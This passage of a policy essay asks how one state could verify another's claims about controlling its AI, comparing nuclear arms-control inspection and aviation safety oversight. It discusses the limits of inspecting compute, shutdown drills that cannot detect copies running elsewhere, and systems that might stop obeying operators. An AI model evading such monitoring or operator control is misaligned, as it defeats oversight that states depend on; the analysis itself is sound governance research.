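With existing methods and enough access, Y could be fairly confident in X's inventory claim for sites as large as the declared one, and much less confident for sites a tenth of that size. Y could check the procedure claim for large training runs if researchers solve the problems of re-running and compute accounting, but it could still miss small departures. Y would also need to know that X had carried out the agreed safety tests on the model it uses. Scher and Thiergart propose running the tests in protected hardware and confirming that the code and weights match those in use. They warn that the science of testing is still at an early stage, so Y might receive an authentic result from a test that measures very little.

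Inspectors can learn no more than that from evidence about computing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. They find no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. X's claim of control therefore remains unresolved.

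A shutdown drill is a partial exception. If X's staff ordered a stop at a moment Y chose, current sensors could show within seconds whether all 100,000 chips had gone idle, and X would reveal almost nothing else. The sensors would not detect copies of the system running elsewhere or show how the system behaves outside a drill.

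## What nuclear arms control shows

Nuclear inspectors faced most of these problems decades ago. They had to avoid learning certain secrets, find sites that states had hidden, and work with governments that suspected every visitor of spying. They made the most progress where there was something to count. The closest nuclear counterpart to X's control claim is a government's promise that people will decide whether to launch its weapons, and no foreign inspector has ever checked such a promise.

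### Three inspections or seven

According to the National Security Archive, scientific experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests by sampling the air and picking up acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic signals. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect from far away. An underground test may produce only a tremor, which seismologists of the time could not always tell from an earthquake, so settling doubtful cases required a visit to the site.

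Governments spent years negotiating the number of inspections. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow proposed three a year in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew the offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, and Moscow was again proposing two or three. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, called this a complete impasse. His *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology* mentions a fallback of five or six, but he had no evidence that Moscow would accept it. In April, American and British diplomats reportedly offered to spread 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

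Daley points out that both proposed numbers of inspections, three and seven, were political judgements and were not derived from seismology. Officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about the American figure. The Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko complained in January 1963 that the Americans still tied the number of inspections to the number of unidentified tremors (State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*).

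The Americans had reason to want more inspections. Suppose Soviet territory produced 60 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 5% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 12% chance. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. Improving the instruments would therefore help more than raising the number of inspections from three to seven. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* suggested in March 1963 that seismology had improved enough to make the American demand look unwarranted. Washington answered that a state could still conceal underground tests below five kilotons.

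Khrushchev accepted automatic seismic stations more readily than human inspectors. In January 1963 he agreed to move two proposed stations to suit Kennedy. The previous summer, the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had tried to explain Khrushchev's resistance to inspectors. In a message quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson wrote that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", but that he probably cared more about hiding "his relative weakness". A state that is behind in AI might also keep inspectors out to hide its weakness.

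The treaty signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from outside. It did not ban underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union later carried out more than a thousand of them. A similar AI agreement would limit the biggest data centres, which satellites can find, but would not cover what AI systems do inside them.

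Monitoring instruments eventually improved. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The treaty also allows on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force, and the United States and China have never ratified it.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

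The IAEA's safeguards are the nearest thing to a working inspectorate on the scale that people propose for AI. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the books much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Inspectors almost always find some discrepancy between recorded and measured nuclear material, because every measurement has some error. They therefore need to know how large a discrepancy matters and how soon they must find it. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

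The deadlines for detecting missing nuclear material are based on how long a state would need to turn it into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Between visits they rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals.

Even with an agreed number, large plants are hard to audit. For example, a plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measure it with a typical error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors balanced its plutonium accounts once a year and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 260 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. Monthly balances would lower that figure to about 22 kilograms, which is still too much, so inspectors at such plants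 also monitor the pipes and tanks. State X's data centre is similarly hard to audit because less than 1% of its computing over ninety days would be enough to break the MIRI cap.

The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium is partly a convention. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and critics have long said the threshold is too high. But states can argue about whether it should be 8 or 4 because they agree that the quantity to measure is the mass of plutonium.

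Inspectors can miss a secret programme entirely, which is a worse problem than measurement error. This happened in Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared, and all of it was accounted for. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

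In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. States that accept it must declare related work even where no nuclear material is present, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal work that stopped years earlier. About 140 states have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary. AI inspectors would also lack an equivalent of the uranium dust, because a building where somebody trained a forbidden model last year may contain no trace of it once the chips and drives are gone.

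Inspectors can detect a violation but have no power to stop it, as happened in North Korea. In 1992 IAEA scientists analysed samples from the country's Yongbyon site and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in 1993 the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

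### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles and never let the IAEA do it. They used satellites to verify their first agreement to limit missiles, signed in 1972. The agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could detect a silo but not the warhead inside it.

Launcher counts soon became a poor proxy for warheads, because new missiles carried several warheads, each with its own target. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, while the number of launchers hardly changed. A speaker in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that the "underlying capacity" of a nuclear weapon does not evolve. That is fair for a single bomb, but the capacity of a launcher evolved quickly. A cap on FLOP has the same weakness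 as a cap on launchers, because better algorithms achieve more with each operation. The nuclear states had the advantage that they could eventually go and count the warheads themselves.

That took until the later treaties, when relations had improved enough for inspections on site. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles even stationed American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors outside an American one. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year. A warhead count worked roughly as follows:

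1. Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, with a serial number for each, and reported changes as they happened.
2. When inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The hosts opened its front section, with covers over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.
5. If the hosts said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

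The inspectors never saw a warhead, and nobody confirmed that the objects counted as warheads were real. This hardly mattered for the treaty, since a state would gain nothing by declaring a fake warhead under a cap. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Both sides accepted this inaccurate count because the rule was simple and applied to both.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so there were no inspections for almost six years before the treaty expired in February 2026. The inspection methods had not failed. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal obstructed an extension.

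Little has replaced New START. Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while the two countries worked out a new framework, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted a new era of arms control that included China. On 19 November, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. They also met Putin there that day, and the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

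In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, proposes that the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their strategic launchers, which would restart arms control with the method of 1972. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 launchers, and China has an estimated 550. He notes that states could check a freeze more easily from a distance, which matters when none of them will admit inspectors.

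### Looking at a warhead without seeing it

A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need a better test than counting covered objects, because a state could hand over dummies. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA set up the Trilateral Initiative to address a closely related problem. The two countries had plutonium and highly enriched uranium that they no longer wanted for weapons, some of it still in classified shapes. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that the material was genuine and stayed out of weapons, without its inspectors learning how to build a bomb.

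Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons, which reveal a great deal about an object's composition and mass. The engineers put the detectors and a computer behind an information barrier, which reduced the measurements to coloured lights. For plutonium, the machine answered three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is it weapons-grade, with less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239?
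- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum mass?

In 2000, American scientists demonstrated a related system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos, using a component from a real weapon. A Russian laboratory later built a version with a threshold of 2 kilograms and demonstrated it in 2009. That machine also had an open mode, in which inspectors could see its full measurements of harmless samples before it switched to showing only the lights. This gave them some reason to trust the machine, though they still had to be sure that it behaved the same way in both modes.

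By the time the initiative ended in 2002, lawyers had drafted a model agreement and engineers had shown that the measurements were feasible. Neither government then put its material under the scheme. Both governments' interest had faded, and they had not settled questions such as how much material to submit and for how long.

The lights also could not distinguish part of a warhead from a plain lump of plutonium metal. A container with 3 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would pass in either case. The negotiators accepted this because they wanted to keep plutonium out of weapons, and the machine measured plutonium. AI inspectors could copy the barrier, but they have no comparable short list of measurements for human control.

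### The hotline and the centre that never opened

Other joint arrangements only carried warnings. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. They chose a teleprinter over a telephone because written messages left less room for misunderstanding. During the Middle East war of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the fighting.

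A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart shortly after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed US territory.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, made warnings routine. Each country staffs its own centre in its own capital. The centres exchange notices in fixed formats, including advance notice of long-range missile tests. Officers who send such messages every week already know who is on the other end when a crisis begins. Russia stopped sending New START notices in 2023 but said it would keep announcing missile launches. In November 2024, it used this channel to give about half an hour's warning before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine.

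A false launch notice would soon be exposed, because a missile launch is so hot and bright that the other side's satellites will see it within moments. Most AI warnings cannot be checked this way. Satellites would not show, for example, that X's staff had been unable to stop a system.

The most ambitious of these bodies, a joint US-Russian center for sharing early-warning data, never opened. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket rising from Norway, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A warning about a runaway AI agent could also fail to get from a foreign ministry to the engineers who need it. In 1998, Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to share data from their early-warning systems.

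The United States and Russia first tried joint monitoring on a small scale. Around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would mishandle the date, Russian and American officers watched for missile launches together in Colorado. In June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Officers from both countries would staff it around the clock and see processed data from both sides' satellites and radars almost as it came in.

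Officially, the project stalled because the two governments could not agree on whether Russia could tax the equipment the Americans brought in, or on who would pay if something went wrong. These disputes were real, but they can't be the whole explanation, because in 2006 the same governments settled a similar liability dispute over a plutonium disposal programme and the centre still did not open. By then they had fallen out over American missile defences, and neither leader cared enough to get the centre opened. Russia also had gaps in its satellite coverage, which a shared screen might have revealed to the Americans every day, much as inspectors might have revealed Khrushchev's weakness. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the centre, but after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 there was little prospect of that.

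The arrangements that lasted required less of both sides. With a hotline or a national centre, each government keeps its own building and staff and decides what to send. The Moscow centre needed a lease, a tax ruling, foreign officers in a capital city and a continuous feed of military data, and a problem with any one of these could hold up the rest. The September 2026 agreement between the United States and China is closer to the hotline. If the two countries later want a joint centre for AI incidents, it would help to settle its tax treatment before they formally announce it.

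### Promises that people will decide

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. It also reports that the states have no agreed definitions and are not holding talks on how to implement or enforce the principle.

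The wording varies a good deal. The United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for both informing and carrying out the president's decision. China, in its 2025 white paper, asks that people take "ultimate responsibility". Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role, but opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" or "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. This objection may suit Russia's interests, but it is correct. An inspector could not check compliance with any of these phrases as they stand.

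Sceptics think Biden and Xi gave up little by promising to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls their statement "low-hanging fruit", since leaders are unlikely to hand that decision to a computer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to delegate it, and that in China one man has the authority to launch. If so, the promise is credible because keeping it suits the leaders who made it, and inspection adds little. This reasoning does not carry over well to State X's data centre, where the aim is to hand more of the work to the AI.

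Governments have not always kept as firm a hold on nuclear launches as one might expect. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders to its missiles if an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to take part. The details became public in the West only in the early 1990s, so for years American officials would have struggled to tell how much of a Soviet retaliation depended on human decisions.

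To verify that humans control a country's nuclear launches, a foreign inspector would have to examine the launch system itself. No government will allow that, because anyone who understood the system well enough to vouch for it might also learn how to disable it. Even full access might not be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) notes that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, worries most about AI in the ordinary intelligence and sensor networks around those systems. It could shape what a president believes about an attack without the president knowing that AI was involved. A person would still give the order, so the government would technically have kept a promise of human control.

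In the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), Darryl Scarborough argues that the principle of human launch authority will mean something only if cooperative security agreements turn it into operational safeguards. Others connected with the association have proposed such safeguards. In *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang propose separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry information between them. Kimball would keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and would not let AI-assisted software choose nuclear targets. He also wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in these systems.

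A physical gap is a much better thing to promise than "human control", because whether a cable connects two computers is a question of fact. But Kimball's expert group would read and discuss reports, not inspect the computers for a cable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for a new generation of safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. These reviews could make the systems safer but would not by themselves prove anything to a rival.

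In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose setting a limit on risk instead of emphasizing the human, for example a chance of accidental launch below one in ten million a year. They borrow the idea from nuclear reactor regulation, where engineers trace each way an accident could unfold and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Suppose false signs of an attack appear once in ten years, backup sensors fail to correct them one time in 100, operators miss the error one time in 50, and a leader then orders a launch one time in 200. These probabilities multiply to one in ten million a year. If the operators come to trust an AI's assessment so much that they miss half of its errors, the risk rises to 25 times the limit, even though the number of people in the loop hasn't changed.

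The approach is good for finding weak points, but using it to reassure a rival still requires someone to supply the numbers. The historical record is too short to provide them. About 80 years without an accidental launch rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above roughly one in 27 a year. Saltini and Pan say there is no simple way to verify pledges of human control, and they accept that countries may also be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. In that case, they think, the attempt would at least have shown how little the pledges guarantee.

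The comparison with civil reactors also weakens the case for an international inspectorate. Y's question about X's AI is much like asking whether operators can shut down a reactor safely. The IAEA publishes safety standards and sends review teams to states that invite them, and parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety review one another's reports. But the agency has no general right to inspect a reactor for safety or order it to close. Those powers belong to national regulators, and the intrusive international inspections cover plutonium and uranium.

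### Plutonium, chips and weights

As supporters of an AI inspectorate point out, chips and fissile material are both scarce, expensive and hard to hide in large quantities, but model weights have none of these properties.

| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a state gets more | Reactors and a plant to separate it | A few specialised factories | By copying a file |
| Quantity that should worry an inspector | 8 kg, by agreement | None agreed; the MIRI draft registers clusters above 16 H100s | One copy |
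| What gives it away | Radiation | Heat and electricity use | Very little until somebody runs it |
| How it changes | Half of it decays in about 24,000 years | Better algorithms get more out of the same chip | Developers can retrain it in days |

Much of what the IAEA has achieved depends on nuclear material being a physical substance that inspectors can measure. If someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, the inventory will be 8 kilograms short. A thief can steal an AI model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

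One answer is that arms control never needed to measure the danger itself. Negotiators limited launchers because they could see them, and because a warhead without a missile is much less of a threat. Model weights are harmless without chips to run them, so an inspectorate could count chips instead of tracking weights. This works for training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but badly for a stolen copy that runs on a few. Counting chips would also establish only the inventory claim.

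Perry World House thinks people exaggerate how much the speed of AI development hinders agreements, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. An agreement made now on AI in nuclear systems would therefore govern capabilities that change over years rather than months. That seems reasonable for a missile command, but at State X's data centre the developer is also the user and can deploy a better model the day it is ready.

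Nuclear inspection has also depended heavily on who was inspecting whom. The IAEA's full safeguards apply to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA inspectors only at civil sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the most powerful states, the United States and China. When the strongest powers opened their arsenals, they let in each other's officers rather than an international agency's, and only for as long as both governments wanted the arrangement to continue.

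## What aviation and other shared systems show

States that would not open a missile base to foreigners let foreign auditors question their aviation regulators, and four European countries have handed control of their upper airspace to a joint centre. For State Y, checking State X's AI is also more like checking air safety than counting plutonium, because air safety depends on people keeping a complicated machine under control.

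### Who checks whom

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by the Chicago Convention of 1944, writes minimum safety standards. States, rather than ICAO, approve aircraft, license pilots and inspect airlines. The state where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design, and the state where an airline is based certifies the airline. States must recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's standards. This spares each country from certifying every aircraft that lands there, but it also means one careless regulator can endanger passengers in other countries.

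ICAO therefore audits the regulators. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes the method. From 2022 to 2024, auditors worked from a standard list of 790 questions. These covered eight areas, such as airworthiness and accident investigation, and eight elements of oversight, from passing an aviation law to fixing known safety problems. If a state cannot produce enough evidence on a question, the auditors mark it unsatisfactory and issue a finding, which stays open until ICAO has verified the remedy. The state's score is:

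effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Every question counts equally. If all 790 apply, a state could fail 39 of them and still score 95%, even if all 39 were about inspecting airlines. ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

The average score rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024, and ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* puts it at 69% for 2025. In 2024 states averaged 78% on the questions about primary legislation but only 57% on those about resolving known safety problems, where the average had risen just two points in ten years. A joint body that audited State X's AI regulator in the same way should expect good laws to appear before good enforcement.

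Scores also go out of date. When ICAO audited states again, 50 scores rose by an average of about 21 points and 39 fell by an average of about 15. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audit activities in 2025 and seven postponements. At 20 a year, visiting all 193 member states once would take nearly ten years. Serkan Simitcioglu, who runs the programme, sees a clear need to explore time limits on old results.

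ICAO credits the audits, along with better technology and other measures, for the fall in fatal accidents since 1999. Nobody has separated the effect of the audits from the rest.

### What a bad audit costs

ICAO cannot ground an airline. Its most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state is letting a company operate without meeting minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO sends the details to all its member states, and each decides how to respond.

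Thailand received such a warning in March 2015 and had 90 days to respond. It did not do enough, and ICAO published a red flag against it, as it had against 12 other countries (listed by GantNews). By then Japan and South Korea had blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO lifted the flag in 2017, after Thailand reorganised its regulator and recertified its airlines. Russia, a much larger country, has been harder to influence. Aviation Week's *ICAO Places Red Flag On Russia’s Ability To Oversee Commercial Fleet* reports the same flag against Russia, whose airlines kept flying at home and to friendly states.

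The European Union goes further by banning airlines from its airspace, and the European Commission can ban every airline from a country whose regulator cannot do its job. After the June 2026 update, the list of banned airlines held 154 names, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. In that update, the Commission removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines from the list in recognition of 20 years of improvement.

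Much of the enforcement in aviation thus comes from control over access to markets and airspace. An airline needs foreign airports, and a country with a failing regulator loses business. State X's data centre would not face the same pressure, because it needs no foreign customers as long as its AI is building a successor.

### Orders from Maastricht

The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre in the Netherlands is the best example of a joint body that gives orders minute by minute. It belongs to EUROCONTROL, the European intergovernmental organisation for air navigation, and controls aircraft above 24,500 feet over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. In 2025 it handled 1,829,242 flights, about 5,000 a day, with an average delay of 17 seconds and no significant safety events, according to EUROCONTROL (2026).

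The centre's authority comes from an agreement the four states signed in 1986, which the Dutch government published in the Tractatenblad as *Overeenkomst inzake de terbeschikkingstelling en exploitatie van installaties en diensten* (1987). The states assigned EUROCONTROL to provide and operate air traffic services for this airspace, and promised it free use of their radar data and radio stations. Each state kept its power to make aviation law, organise its own airspace, and deal with airlines and ICAO. EUROCONTROL pays for damage its services cause, unless the fault lies in equipment or data a state supplied.

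The states also kept close control of the centre. Decisions about its operations and budget needed two thirds of the votes cast in EUROCONTROL and the agreement of all four states. Since an amendment took effect in 2022, the four have made these decisions in their own body, again unanimously, while the centre's director manages its daily work. Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord* (2021), the bill by which Luxembourg approved the amendment, gives the details. Any of the four may leave with six years' notice, but must pay the resulting costs.

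At Maastricht, four states with vetoes have given a joint centre real authority over moving aircraft, which it uses thousands of times a day. The states vote on budgets and work programmes well in advance, and a controller who sees two aircraft converging tells one of them to turn without waiting for a vote. This arrangement avoids the problem raised by sceptics of joint command, that governments cannot vote fast enough in an emergency.

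Controllers' orders are easy to obey, though. A turn uses a little extra fuel, and the pilots want to avoid a collision as much as the controller does. If State X obeyed an order to stop its data centre, it might lose its lead over a rival. The four states are also close allies, yet the agreement did not come into force until February 1990, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the Provision and Operation of Air Traffic Services*. They hoped that other EUROCONTROL members would hand over their upper airspace too, but none has.

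The four states also did not all give up the same amount of control. ATC Network's *Netherlands Airspace Vision gains new ground with civil-military integration* reports that Maastricht has controlled Dutch military flights in the upper airspace since 2018. Belgium's military controllers use the same computer system as Maastricht but still direct their own traffic, according to EUROCONTROL's *Civil and military air traffic control in Belgium*. A state joining an AI body might likewise place its civilian data centres under joint control and keep control of its military ones.

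### Two orders over Überlingen

Germany had a looser arrangement in the south, where controllers from the Swiss company Skyguide directed aircraft over German territory. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing collided in this airspace near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

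One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic that night while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had shut off the main telephone lines and the early warning of conflicts on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and repeatedly tried to call him, but could not get through.

Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance device called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their devices exchange signals and choose opposite manoeuvres, so one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The Zurich controller could not see these instructions. Within seconds of each other, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the controller ordered them to descend. He repeated the order 14 seconds later and they obeyed him, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The Boeing's crew were also descending, following TCAS. The aircraft collided about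 half a minute later.

The crews had no single rule to follow. According to Albright, American regulations directed pilots to obey TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, while ICAO's did not address such conflicts. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that ICAO's procedures were ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The planes collided after one crew obeyed TCAS and the other did not. They would not have collided if both crews had obeyed it, and the Russian airliner would probably have passed below the Boeing if both had ignored it.

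A near miss had already exposed the fault in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board almost collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. Japan's investigators asked ICAO to clarify the rule, but their report came out eleven days after Überlingen. ICAO changed its regulations in November 2003, so that a TCAS instruction now takes precedence over a controller's (MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts the sequence). Engineers improved the device's ability to reverse its advice when one crew does the opposite of what TCAS instructed. Europe required the new version on all airliners from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

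The new rule gives a machine's instructions priority over a human controller's. Pilots could accept that because TCAS does one narrow job, has more recent information about the other aircraft than the controller does, and can be switched off. A rule that people should always overrule the machine would have been worse here, which is a reason not to equate human control with a person approving each step.

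State X's operators could face conflicting instructions, as the Russian crew did, if a joint body ordered them to stop their system while their own government ordered them to keep it running. A treaty would have to settle beforehand whose order they should obey and make the delegation of authority to the joint body legally sound. In 2006 a German court held that Germany had never validly transferred control of its airspace to Skyguide and was therefore liable for the collision. The government appealed, and the parties later settled.

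### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. It does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve work on its behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to them, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and many of the FAA staff reviewing the system did not learn of the change. Boeing had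 also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within about four seconds.

Other countries' regulators relied heavily on the FAA's certification and re-examined only selected points. They all depended on the same assessment, so their approvals added far less independent evidence than the same number of separate assessments would have. Inspectors from ten states would have the same problem if they all worked from the safety case written by State X's developer.

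After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the design might cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so on 12 March. The FAA, the regulator that knew the aircraft best, followed on 13 March. Each state could close its own airspace without waiting for a joint body to vote. European regulators then did their own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA, and Chinese airlines did not fly it again until January 2023.

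Letting each state halt flights independently therefore worked better than relying on a single trusted regulator. An aircraft needs a state's permission to land there, but an AI in State X's data centre can do damage abroad without such permission, so State Y would have no similar power to halt it.

### Fixed designs and learning machines

The change to MCAS was dangerous because certification applies to a particular design. The manufacturer submits drawings, software and test results, and the regulator approves exactly that configuration. Every aircraft built has to match it, and any significant change needs a new approval.

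Regulators depend on a fixed design because testing alone cannot establish the reliability they want. A failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this with 95% confidence through flight testing alone. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a thousand years. Engineers instead analyse how each part could fail and multiply the probabilities, and they trace each piece of critical software back to a written requirement. Both methods assume the design will not change.

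Machine learning fits this scheme badly even when the system stays fixed, since nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. In a roadmap published in 2024, the FAA distinguished AI that finishes learning before approval from AI that keeps learning in service, and planned to start with the former because it is simpler. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Its approach covers models whose developers freeze the weights before approval, and begins with systems that assist people or work alongside them. In early 2026 these rules were still proposals, and regulators had no agreed way to certify a system that keeps learning in flight.

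State X's system is well outside that scope. Nobody has written down everything it is supposed to do, and it helps build its own replacement. Aviation regulators, with decades of experience and the power to refuse any product, have so far chosen to start with much easier cases.

### Chemical weapons, test explosions and epidemics

A joint body can also fail because nobody uses its strongest powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states, and its inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but none has done so since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997.

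States hold back from making challenges because they may have to reveal how they know about a site, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and can expect a challenge in return. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile. Its forces used sarin again in 2017, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the organisation, but no state challenged it. The threat of a challenge may have deterred other states, but this is difficult to measure. States would have the same reasons to hold back over AI, and the MIRI draft treaty adds another obstacle by requiring its council's consensus.

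The body that runs the test-ban monitoring network has much less power. It sends member states the raw data from its stations along with its own analysis, and they decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion and what to do about it. Governments that distrust its staff can analyse the data themselves. This has helped the network to operate for decades even though the treaty behind it has never entered into force. An AI body could share satellite pictures and power readings in the same way, since several states can interpret them independently. However, neither would reveal that a system had stopped obeying its operators.

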